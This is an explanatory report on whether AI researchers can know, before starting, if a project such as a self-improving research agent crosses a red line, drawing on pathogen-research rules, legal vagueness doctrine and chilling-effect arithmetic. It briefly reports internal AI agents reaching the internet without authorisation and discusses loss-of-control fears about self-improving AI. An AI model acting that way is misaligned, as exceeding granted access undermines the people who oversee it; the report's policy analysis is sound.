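# Making research red lines knowable to individual AI researchers before they start

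## What a researcher needs to know before starting

A research red line is a limit that research must not cross, whatever its expected benefits. Biologists have argued over where to set such limits since the 1970s, when recombinant DNA technology, which joins genetic material from different organisms, led to a short-lived moratorium (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023, *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*). The argument is newer in AI, and in 2026 much of it concerned systems that improve themselves. Most people who call for limits address governments or large companies, but individual researchers do the work and have to decide whether a particular project crosses a line. A red line is knowable in advance if a researcher can tell before starting a project whether it would cross that line.

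### The student's problem

Suppose a doctoral student plans to train an open-weight language model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, to run machine-learning experiments by itself. The model would propose a change to a training recipe, write the code, launch the run, read the result and try again. The student has read that nobody should build self-improving AI.

The people behind that prohibition worry that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and that humans could lose control of the resulting systems. More than 20 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave this warning in September 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Voters seem to share the worry. In polling on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of principles from a coalition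 that includes faith groups and labour unions, 76% agreed that nobody should design AI to self-replicate, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The question combined all four, so it is hard to say how many respondents had anything like the student's project in mind.

To decide, the student would first need to know what counts as self-improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that researchers use the term for very different work: a model revising its own draft, a model training on data it generated, an agent rewriting its own code, a system conducting AI research. They sort the work by what improves and by who checks the improvement. They think the safety stakes are concentrated in systems that validate their own changes without human review and also alter the criteria for "better".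 In nearly all the papers they surveyed, an automatic signal checks the improvement and a human audits the outcome.

The student's project could fall into either category. If the agent finds a better recipe for small image classifiers and the student reads the results each morning, the agent hasn't improved itself. It arguably has if the student feeds its discoveries back into its own training and leaves the loop running. The two versions might differ by only a few lines of code, and the phrase "self-improving AI" does not distinguish them.

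A researcher also needs to know whether a red line applies to them. *Red lines*, a global call for limits on AI, asks governments for an international agreement. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) is a plea to "everyone building frontier AI". A student with a few rented processors is not doing that, although their published method might help people who are. The prohibition might also apply only above some level of computing power or ability. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that policymakers specify which automated AI research activities are likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis. If policymakers have not yet done this, the student cannot look up whether the prohibition covers their work.

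Colleagues would probably tell the student to go ahead. ICLR (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on building powerful and reliable self-improving systems, and the organisers accepted 110 papers (ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement, *Accepted Papers*, 2026). *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes a method very close to the student's plan. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that work) and used a second model to predict the results of experiments so that they didn't have to run them all. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), whose title could almost define what the red line forbids, reports a similar method.

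Common practice is weak evidence that a practice is safe, but it is the evidence a student can easily get. Asking more widely may damage the student's reputation. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. One of them, a PhD student, said that academics who raise such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

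### When a rule can take effect

Somebody could stop a project when the researcher chooses a question, applies for funding, starts work or publishes, or when the result is deployed. Stopping at the beginning wastes the least work, since a student who drops an idea in the first week loses only that week.

The funding application is a natural place to apply a rule, because it is the first point at which somebody else can read a written plan, and the funder can withhold money. But screening has to begin before the form is nearly finished. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, advises universities that the review US funders now require for pathogen work cannot reliably happen at the final stage of grant submission. Small computing projects often skip this point, because a student with a stipend and an account on the department's cluster may never write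 a grant proposal for the project. The next chance to apply the rule is when the work starts, if anyone is there to give or refuse permission.

A researcher can know a rule before starting work even if it is enforced only afterwards. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* observes that rules on how humans use AI would typically work after the event, through penalties for violations. Police also fine drivers after they speed, but drivers can read the speed limit beforehand. Later enforcement becomes a problem when nobody can say what the rule means until someone has judged a finished piece of work.

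If the student first learns from a conference reviewer that the project crossed a line, the student has already spent two years on it and may have no thesis. Rejecting the paper may also do little to protect anyone else, because the code exists, collaborators know the method, and the student can still post the paper online. Scientists had already made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals when the dispute over publishing the work began, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that the limits on publication lasted only a few months.

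With AI agents, the harm may also come before publication. Stan mentions an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. A publication rule would not have prevented this, because editors and conference reviewers are not involved in how a company runs its internal agents.

Before a project starts, a researcher can know which activities it involves (which model, which data, whether a human approves each step) but can only estimate its outcomes, and some dangerous results come as a surprise. Any prohibition set in advance that depends on outcomes will therefore leave some cases open until the work is under way, so the rule-maker needs a second check during the project.

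### Five attempts at a usable rule

Universities, governments, publishers and companies have all tried to turn concerns about research into standards people can apply. Most of the evidence comes from five of these efforts.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research whose results others could easily misapply to cause serious harm. Between 2012 and 2024, the US government issued a series of DURC policies for federally funded scientists and institutions. Scientists checked their projects against lists of agents and types of experiment, a committee at the institution decided whether a project was of concern, and the funding agency approved a plan to reduce the risk. The penalty for violations was loss of federal funding. The policies mostly did not cover privately funded work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function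 Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

**Gain-of-function review.** Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties, and the worrying ones make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its policies on dual-use research of concern with a ban on federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Before applying for funding, the lead scientist makes the first judgement on whether the project falls under the ban and signs a statement recording it. An institutional committee then examines the proposal, as does a national review body if the project might fall under the ban. Scientists must stop work that later comes to fall under the ban, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

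An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews its institution's research on human subjects, from drug trials to questionnaires, before it begins. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Except in some low-risk categories, researchers may not recruit anyone until the board has decided. It can also suspend a study later, and a university that neglects the rules can lose permission to run federally funded studies on people. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) lists IRBs as one of three pillars of institutional oversight in biomedical research.

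A publication norm is a conference, journal or laboratory's rule or custom about what its authors may publish and how. Editors and reviewers normally apply it to finished work. They can reject a paper or ask for details to be left out, but the authors can often publish elsewhere. A laboratory can apply its internal norm earlier, because managers can tell staff at the outset what they will never be allowed to publish.

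**Scaling policies.** A scaling policy is an AI company's published set of commitments on what it will do when its models reach given capabilities. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company must add safeguards or halt. Company staff test the model during or after training, and company executives decide what follows. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) criticises this arrangement because "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits". A company that breaks its commitments mainly risks its reputation. An engineer at the company may learn little about a single experiment from the policy, because the threshold concerns the abilities of a whole model.

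The student's project involves no pathogens or human subjects, and the student does not work for an AI company. Of the five regimes, only publication norms apply to the project, and only near its end.

### What to compare

A prohibition can be written as a bright-line rule or as a standard, and many real texts mix the two. A bright-line rule is triggered by a fact that anyone can check without weighing values, such as a named agent or a number. A standard, such as a ban on "unreasonable risk", takes judgement to apply. Bright lines make it easier for researchers to know where they stand, but a forecasting researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. For example, a ban on training runs above a certain size is easy to apply, but it would allow a small, cleverly designed run that was dangerous.

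The first measure of comparison is clarity. A rule is clear to the extent that researchers who apply it to the same project before starting agree with each other and with the answer the enforcer would give. The World Economic Forum piece sets a slightly different test, that the prohibited behaviour be "well-defined and measurable". A finished agent's benchmark score is measurable, but the student cannot measure it until the agent exists.

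The clarity of a rule needs to be measured rather than taken from its makers' description. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the July 2026 pathogen policy a "single, clear standard". But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that within two weeks of the policy's release, even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would complicate the rules.

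The second measure is false positives, projects that reviewers flag or stop even though they don't pose the danger the rule targets. The opposite error is a false negative, a project that poses the danger but that nobody flags. Broad wording easily produces false positives. Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that "powerful generative AI research" should come under the DURC framework, and a cautious reader could take that to include the student along with much of the field.

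The third measure is the chilling effect, in which researchers give up permitted work for fear that someone may judge it forbidden. To see how the measures interact, suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed projects are dangerous, and that reviewers stop 9 of the dangerous ones and 50 of the harmless ones. A critic could point out that 85% of the stopped projects (50 of 59) were harmless, and a defender that reviewers stopped only about 5% of harmless projects (50 of 990). Both figures are correct, and they differ because dangerous projects are rare. Now suppose that fear leads researchers to withdraw a tenth of the other 940 harmless projects. That removes 94 more, nearly twice as many as the reviewers stopped by mistake, and leaves no record of them. The one dangerous project that reviewers missed may still matter more than all these losses if it is harmful enough.

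These counts assume that people agree on which projects are dangerous, but in AI they often do not. Of the 25 researchers in the study by Field and colleagues, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, while two dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will count every stopped project as a false positive.

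### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory comes first because, given assumptions about how cautious researchers are and how heavy the penalty is, one can use it to predict when a vague rule will deter harmless work, though not how much work it deters in practice. A reader can check a rule's wording more directly by going through it phrase by phrase and asking whether a researcher would have each required fact before starting, but this doesn't show whether real readers agree.

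In controlled comparisons, researchers give the same project to several people or committees and check whether their verdicts agree. This is the best evidence on clarity, though reviewers can agree and all be wrong.

Administrative records show how many projects officials stopped, changed or cleared, so they are mostly evidence about false positives. They are poor evidence about false negatives, because a project that nobody flagged usually has no record of its danger. Audits can find some of these missed projects. Under the July 2026 policy, for example, the national review body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists state that their work is not covered.

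Evidence of chilling effects has to come from outside the files. Researchers can report in surveys whether they dropped a project and why, but people who dislike a rule have a reason to overstate its harm. Output data, such as the number of papers on a topic before and after a rule, do not depend on anyone's memory, but a fall in papers may come from a funding cut or a change of fashion.

Unlike averages, case reports can establish when particular researchers could first have known that their project was a problem, and what they knew at the time. Writers tend to pick cases that ended in scandal, so a collection of case reports doesn't show how often a rule fails.

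## Theory: when a prohibition can be known, and what vagueness costs

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) bases an economic analysis of law on when a law's content is settled. He calls a law a "rule" if lawmakers settle its content in advance, and a "standard" if an adjudicator settles it after people have acted. A speed limit is a rule because officials set it before anyone drives. A ban on reckless driving is a standard, so drivers have to guess what a court will later decide is reckless.

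Rules usually take more work to create than standards, because someone has to study the danger before choosing a number or writing a list. But standards usually take more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict a later judgement, and the adjudicator then has to decide each case. Suppose an expert panel would need 2,000 hours to list the self-improvement experiments that are too dangerous, and each researcher would need one hour to check a project against the list. Without the list, each researcher would need 20 hours of reading and asking around. The list saves time overall once there are more than about 105 projects (2,000 divided by 19). For comparison, the ICLR workshop on self-improving systems accepted 110 papers. If only three laboratories in the world could run the experiments, writing the list would probably waste effort.

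In practice, most students would guess or not think about it rather than spend the 20 hours. Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to act as the law requires when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are planning. A court might give a perfect account of "unreasonable risk" three years from now, but that would be too late to affect what the student does this week.

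Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, a distinction he restated in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). Lawmakers can write a short rule or one with many exceptions, and judges applying a standard can consider a few facts or many. So critics who say that bright lines stop harmless work and miss dangerous work are often objecting to short rules. A standard can also become knowable if an agency publishes guidance, with worked examples, before anyone acts. All of this assumes that the panel can find the right answer if it spends enough time, but with a new technology it may spend 2,000 hours and still choose the wrong number.

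### Fair notice

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts can strike down a criminal law because people could not tell what it forbade. Legislators must define an offence so that "ordinary people can understand what conduct is prohibited", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025). The warning must come before the act. In *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance partly because it gave no fair notice that a person's "contemplated conduct" was illegal. The Court also objected that the ordinance left the police almost free to arrest whomever they liked. It has since called preventing such arbitrary enforcement the more important part of the doctrine. Research faces the same danger, since a committee with a vague rule can stop the projects of people it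 dislikes.

Two of the cases that the Congressional Research Service describes involve language close to that of research policy. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for conduct presenting "a serious potential risk" of injury. The justices accepted that some crimes plainly fitted the description but still found the clause hopelessly indeterminate. A ban on AI research that poses a "serious potential risk" would use almost the same words. The other case involved a law against selling chemicals "substantially similar" to controlled drugs. A court held it too vague to apply to particular defendants because there was no scientific consensus on whether their substance was chemically similar to a controlled drug. "Recursive self-improvement" also sounds technical, and researchers use it for very different things.

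The vagueness doctrine is an imprecise test of clarity. Judges do not expect legislators to foresee every case, and they think it fair that someone who deliberately goes close to a line bears the risk of crossing it. Johnson (2023), a legal scholar, argues that the official test "hardly explains" which laws the Supreme Court strikes down.

The rule against vague laws also gives much less protection when the government threatens to withhold money rather than to imprison people, and most research rules work through money. In *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump* (2026), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a vagueness challenge to a presidential order that told agencies to end equity-related grants. The court relied on a 1998 Supreme Court decision about arts funding, which held that when the government acts as a patron, "the consequences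 of imprecision are not constitutionally severe" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Lifts Injunction on DEI Executive Orders* explains the court's reasoning that grant recipients may adjust their work to keep the money, but the law doesn't force them to. In a separate opinion in the 1998 case, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Antonin Scalia went further because he thought the rule didn't apply to funding at all.

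In 2025 a federal judge found that NIH had cancelled research grants without defining the categories of research it was prohibiting, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants* reports. The Supreme Court let the cancellations go ahead, largely because it thought the claims belonged in a different court, but SCOTUSblog notes that it left in place the ruling against the agency's guidance documents. A court might look harder at a five-year exclusion from federal funding, which resembles a punishment more than a lost grant competition does. Still, researchers shouldn't count on judges to make a funding rule clear, so the people who write the rule will probably have to provide fair notice themselves.

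### Can a researcher be blamed for crossing an invisible line?

A researcher might lose in court and still not deserve blame. Most philosophers accept a knowledge condition on moral responsibility, under which people are to blame for a wrong act only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and that it was wrong. The hard part is deciding when someone should have known. Aristotle observed that lawmakers punish people for not knowing a law that they should have known and easily could have known.

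Philosophers call ignorance culpable when the person is to blame for it. In a 1983 article, Holly Smith traced that blame to an earlier failure to find out. One of her examples is a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. A student who never opened the department's research policy is in roughly the same position. But suppose the student read the policy, asked a supervisor and searched for a definition of self-improving AI, and found that nobody with authority had given one. Unlike the doctor, that student could not have learned what they needed to know by reading more, because no authoritative definition existed.

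Gideon Rosen took the argument further in 2004. If the doctor didn't realise that he ought to be reading the journal, Rosen would ask whether he was to blame for that ignorance too, and so on backwards. Rosen concluded that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame. His critics think this excuses lazy and arrogant people, who often don't realise that they should check. Professions can stop this regress in practice. Once a department has told every new student to consult a particular page before starting a project, a student who skips it knows they were supposed to read it.

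A researcher who expects an experiment to endanger people and runs it anyway is reckless, even if the red line is vague or no rule covers the experiment. Red lines most need to reach researchers who sincerely see no danger, because their own judgement won't stop them. But it is hard to blame them for crossing a line if they could not have found out where it was.

Legislators sometimes deal with vagueness by punishing only people who knew they were breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that such a requirement can save a vague statute from being struck down, since nobody who knew can complain of having had no notice. But an AI engineer who is liable only for knowingly building a model with a dangerous ability would have a reason not to test for that ability. A rule-maker could avoid this by requiring the test and penalising people who skip it.

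### What can trigger a prohibition

Whether a researcher could have known depends a great deal on which fact triggers the prohibition. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Trigger | Example of a ban | What the researcher can observe before starting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Research meant to produce an AI that humans cannot shut down | Their own purpose | Others can't check it, and people who mean well can still cause harm |
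| Material | Work with a named pathogen, or with a model above a given size | Almost everything | Dangerous materials may be missing from the list |
| Method | An agent that retrains itself with no human approving each change | The planned procedure | Plans change, and new methods appear |
| Expected outcome | Work likely to speed up AI research greatly | Only a forecast | Informed people disagree about the forecast |
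| Measured capability | A model that can do a month of research unaided | The starting model's score, but not the finished model's | The answer may come after the danger |

Intent matters most in ordinary morality, and researchers know their own intentions better than anyone else does. But the student with the self-running agent only wants to finish a thesis, so a ban based on harmful purpose would never apply to them. Such a ban could also wrongly apply to safety research. A researcher might deliberately train a deceptive model to learn how to detect deception, and a reviewer would have to decide whether the relevant intent was to make the model or to protect people from similar models.

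Materials and methods are much easier to check because they appear in the plan. If the student decides in month six to remove the human approval step, they can check the rule again before making the change. Knowing in advance then means knowing before each significant step, not only on the first day.

A ban based on expected outcomes raises the problem of whose expectations count. Using the researcher's own expectations exempts optimists, while using a reasonable expert's requires the researcher to predict what experts would predict. Such bans are appealing because they come closest to what people fear, but a beginner would probably struggle to apply one.

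Capability may be the most scientific trigger for a finished model, but before training, the only score available is the starting model's. A rule-maker could ban certain methods on any starting model whose score already exceeds a set threshold. The student could then look up whether the ban applies, but the rule would produce some false negatives, since a weak starting model might improve more than anyone expected.

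### Rare dangers and false alarms

The earlier example, in which 85% of the stopped projects were harmless, assumed that one project in 100 was dangerous. Suppose instead that only one in 1,000 is, or 10 out of 10,000. Reviewers again catch 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 5% of the rest:

- Harmless projects: 10,000 − 10 = 9,990
- Harmless projects flagged: 5% of 9,990, or about 500
- All flagged projects: 9 + 500 = 509
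- Share of flags that are correct: 9 ÷ 509, or about 1.8%

So more than 98% of the researchers who receive a flag are planning something harmless, even though the reviewers correctly judge 95% of harmless projects and 90% of dangerous ones. For half the flags to be correct, the reviewers could wrongly flag only 9 harmless projects, or fewer than one in a thousand. It seems unlikely that anyone could apply a phrase like "unreasonable risk" that accurately.

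Review is still useful, because a flag raises the probability that a project is dangerous from one in 1,000 to about one in 57. If a second committee reviewed the 509 flagged projects with the same accuracy, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about 8 dangerous projects and 25 harmless ones, so nearly a quarter of its flags would be correct. But two committees that read the same misleading phrase might well make the same mistakes, and then the second review would help much less.

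Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a flag. If each leads to a two-day discussion, they take about 1,000 working days in total, which seems worthwhile for catching nine projects that could each kill many people. If each flag ends the project, society gives up about 55 harmless projects for every dangerous one it stops. That could still be worthwhile for pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but it wouldn't be for modest harms or for dangers that turn out to be imaginary.

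Nobody knows how many AI projects are dangerous, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on that number. If only one of the 10,000 projects were dangerous, about 0.2% of the flags would be correct.

### Fear of being misjudged

These figures leave out researchers who never submit a project because they fear a false alarm. The standard account of this behaviour is *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), an article about free speech. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) quotes its central claim: "The very essence of a chilling effect is an act of deterrence."

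Schauer thought deterrence was harmful only when it made people give up things they were entitled to do. A law against bribery that makes people give up bribery has worked. He argued that even people who are sure they are within the law can be deterred, because courts make mistakes and a rational person takes that into account. His theory differs from the funding cases in that he counted the loss of a government benefit as a punishment, along with fines and prison. Judges may be right that a vague funding rule is constitutional, but it can still frighten people away from permitted work.

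The fear is easy to put into a formula. Let *B* be what a project is worth to the researcher, *L* the loss if someone judges it over the line, and *p* the chance of that judgement. A researcher who weighs only these things drops the project when

*p* × *L* > *B*

If the loss is 20 times the benefit, a 5% chance of that loss (*p* = 1/20) cancels out the value of the project, and any higher chance makes it a bad bet. A factor of 20 is plausible for a junior scientist who stands to gain one paper and could lose years of funding.

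The reviewers in the earlier calculation wrongly flagged exactly 5% of harmless projects. If every flag brought the full penalty, and researchers could not tell which harmless projects would be flagged, all 9,990 would be at the point where going ahead is no longer worthwhile. The reviewers would wrongly stop about 500 projects, while fear of the penalty could stop nearly twenty times as many.

Researchers are less likely to abandon a project if either the penalty or the chance of being flagged is lower. If a flag only causes a delay that reduces the project's value by a tenth, a 5% chance of one reduces the expected value by half a percent, and hardly anyone would quit. If the penalty stays severe but a clearer rule brings the chance down to 1%, the expected loss falls to a fifth of the benefit and the project goes ahead. Rule-makers can lower the penalty for honest mistakes with a safe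 harbour, or lower the uncertainty with an advance ruling.

The formula also implies that a vague rule may leave risky fields to the researchers who worry least, which is the opposite of what the rule's supporters want. Suppose two researchers have the same idea and face the same penalty, but a cautious one puts the chance of trouble at 10% and a bold one puts it at 1%. The cautious researcher drops the idea and the bold one pursues it. Society also loses more than the researcher's calculation suggests, because most of the value of a good result goes to other people.

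Penney doubts that people calculate like this. He cites many experiments in which people did not weigh costs and benefits as deterrence theory assumes, and points out that people often don't know the law well enough for it to affect their choices. He thinks chilling effects are largely social, with people conforming to what they think others expect, and that a threat aimed at a particular person has more effect than a general one. That fits the PhD student in the study by Field and colleagues who worried about ridicule but faced no threat under any rule. If Penney is right, students could still avoid a topic because their supervisors frown on it, even if their department published a perfectly clear policy.

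His objection makes the formula less reliable for predicting how many projects researchers will drop. It weakens the formula's practical advice much less, because clearer rules and milder penalties for honest mistakes should also help people who decide by rough feeling. A legal scholar Penney quotes adds that when people think the law is unknowable, some become too cautious and others stop caring about it.

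### The case against bright lines

A bright line leaves almost no chance of a wrong judgement for anyone well away from it. It also limits wishful thinking. People who want to run an experiment are good at persuading themselves that its risks are reasonable, but it is harder for them to persuade themselves that they aren't using a virus the rule names.

The oldest objection to bright-line rules is that people can evade them. If a rule forbids training runs above a given amount of computing, a laboratory can stop just short of it or split one run into two. Some of this is harmless, because a smaller run may be safer. It becomes evasion when the laboratory avoids triggering the rule but the danger remains. Drug makers did this by altering a molecule slightly so that it was no longer on the list of controlled substances. American legislators responded by banning "substantially similar" chemicals,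 which replaced a bright line with a standard that even chemists could not always apply.

Bright lines also go out of date. Suppose a rule limits the computing a project may use, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a laboratory could reach the ability that originally worried the rule-maker with an eighth of the computing, well below the limit. The same limit might also cover large, routine projects that no longer worry anyone.

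A list can also give false security. A committee that finds no listed agent in a proposal may stop its review there, and the researcher may take that as proof that the work is safe. A warning that unlisted work can also be forbidden would bring back the uncertainty that the list was meant to remove.

The best reply is probably to combine a hard line with a review zone. A rule-maker might ban experiments above a set level of computing, require researchers to consult a committee about those above a tenth of that level, and leave smaller ones alone. Related runs would count together, so researchers could not avoid the limits by splitting up an experiment. The rule-maker could also require review of unusual methods at any scale, which would help with dangers that nobody has listed. The committee would still have to use judgement, so researchers inside the zone could not be sure of its answer.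 But they could know in advance that they had to ask, and those who asked honestly would face a delay rather than a penalty. False alarms limit how wide the zone can be. If it covered most of the field, nearly everyone would again be subject to a standard rather than a clear rule, and would also have to wait for review.

Expiry dates partly address obsolescence. If a limit lapses after two years unless someone renews it, the rule-maker has to review the evidence again, repeating the work that Kaplow identified as the main burden of a rule. A distracted agency might let a necessary limit lapse, so it may be safer to keep the old limit in force provisionally and give the agency a deadline to review it. A student starting a four-year doctorate could not know what the limit would be in year three, but could see the review date on the first day and plan the riskiest experiment around it.

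## Pathogen research rules: what the texts say

Between 2012 and 2026 the US government issued six main texts on dangerous pathogen research. Officials worried about nearly the same kinds of experiment throughout, but the rules applied to different microbes over time, which made a large difference to what a scientist could know in advance.

### How the trigger moved

Much of the wording goes back to 2004, when a committee of the National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven "experiments of concern". They included experiments that would defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, or make it more virulent, easier to spread or harder to detect. The Fink committee's list was advisory and was not limited to particular microbes.

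The 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern used a similar set of seven experiment types but applied only to projects with one of 15 named agents and toxins. For those projects, funding agencies at first judged whether others could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm. The 2014 policy gave the first step to scientists, who had to alert their institutions to worrying work with a listed agent such as avian influenza or Ebola virus, as The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reported. A White House official quoted by Medical Xpress (2014) said this was because scientists know their own research best and new concerns may arise after the government has finished its review.

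The list was clear enough that a scientist who worked with none of its 15 agents could tell within a minute that the policy did not apply. Projects that involved a listed agent required judgement. Medical Xpress reported that when officials checked a few hundred of these, only a handful met the criteria. But the list did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Weeks after releasing the 2014 policy, the Obama administration announced a separate funding pause for gain-of-function work on those two viruses and influenza (Reason, 2025).

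The 2017 framework let that funding resume after a review by the health department. Researchers needed the review if they could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", roughly a microbe made more transmissible or virulent that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. With no list to check, they had to forecast what the altered microbe would do. Klotz and Koblentz (2018) thought the principles reasonable, but they subtitled their article, *New pathogen research rules*, "Gain of function, loss of clarity".

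In 2024 officials combined the two approaches. They defined one category of research by a longer list of agents together with nine kinds of experimental outcome, and a second by pathogens with pandemic potential. The rules covered more experiments than before but fewer than officials had first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The U.S. Government also published more than 50 pages of guidance on how to apply them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance".

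Scientists hardly had a chance to use the policy. NIH planned to request the new paperwork from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research in the meantime. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and until then even a careful scientist could not be sure which rules applied.

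The order kept seven outcomes very close to those of 2012 and dropped the list of agents. In *DGOF Research elements of EO 14292*, Mackelprang (2025) examined the order's definition for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a partnership of researchers, companies and government. The definition had three parts: the research enhances a disease agent's pathogenicity or transmissibility, it "could result in significant societal consequences", and it seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes. Mackelprang could not tell whether a project had to meet all three, and warned that the phrase about consequences could cover low-risk work to develop home tests for common viruses.

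The 2026 policy fixed some of this. It inserted "negative" before "societal consequences", defined the phrase, and joined it to the outcomes with "and". But it left out the part about pathogenicity and transmissibility, and it added research with "a substantial risk" of achieving an outcome. The United States Government text describes the change as a "shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

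### One investigator, one project

Suppose a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, wants to know how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a promising new antibiotic. The investigator plans to expose the bacteria to the drug in a secure laboratory and study the survivors. Under the 2014 policy, the investigator could have stopped checking the rules after reading the list, because the tuberculosis bacterium was not on it.

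Under the July 2026 policy, the investigator first asks whether the project uses a "biological agent". The United States Government takes the definition from criminal law, and it covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. The test is easy to apply but excludes very little, since bread mould qualifies as well as the tuberculosis bacterium.

Next come the seven outcomes:

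1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules);
2. disrupting helpful immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
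6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. producing or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent.

The tuberculosis project looks like the third, though this is arguable because the policy refers to "clinically or agriculturally useful" interventions. If the antibiotic is still in trials, one reader might say it isn't clinically useful yet, and another that its likely usefulness is the whole reason to study it.

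The investigator then has to decide whether the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The drafters define this as an event with a "substantially negative" outcome or effects in an area such as public health, agriculture or the economy, which is hardly more precise. Their examples are more helpful and include a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity, but they give no number of patients or dollars. The drafters also count information hazards, the harm that people could do with published knowledge, so a secure laboratory doesn't rule out such consequences.

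Careful readers of the policy could disagree about whether it permits this project. One who knows tuberculosis might conclude that it plainly does. Scientists don't usually regard tuberculosis as a likely source of a dangerous epidemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. Another reader might answer that this project is designed to produce bacteria that an antibiotic can't treat, and that the policy requires only that severe consequences "could" follow.

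If the investigator decides that the project may be covered, the investigator and an institutional committee of at least five life-science experts write an initial risk-benefit analysis before the application is submitted. If the funding agency is interested, the investigator and committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A single national review body examines both and should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. If the investigator decides that the project is not covered, the investigator signs a statement saying so, and a designated official at the institution certifies the application.

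Investigators must keep assessing their project after it is funded. If it starts to look as though it may meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. This part of the policy works fairly well for an honest scientist who gets an unexpected result, because it specifies what to do next. But the government can penalise a "failure to recognize" unanticipated dangerous research. Mackelprang had asked officials to judge scientists by what they understood about a hazard at the time, but the final text does not promise this.

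### Dangerous and potentially dangerous

The policy has two categories. The government funds no projects in the first, so a scientist needs to know which category a project belongs to.

| | Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) | Potential DGOF |
|---|---|---|
| Link to one of the seven outcomes | The research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" it | The research "could potentially result in" it |
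| Harm | It "could result in significant negative societal consequences" | The same words |
| Federal money | Prohibited | Possible after national review |
| If it emerges during a project | Halt immediately and report within 24 hours | Halt, analyse the risk and inform the funder |

The first row contains three different triggers. "Seeks" depends on the scientist's aim, "has a substantial risk" depends on a forecast, and "achieves" depends on a result that nobody has before starting. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, made this objection in the article that Huxiu translated, saying that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it.

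The drafters help somewhat with forecasts by defining "has the potential". A project has the potential for an outcome if experts in the relevant science would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely" don't count. Scientists therefore don't have to consider every remote possibility, but an optimist can't rely on a private opinion, because the standard is what informed colleagues would expect.

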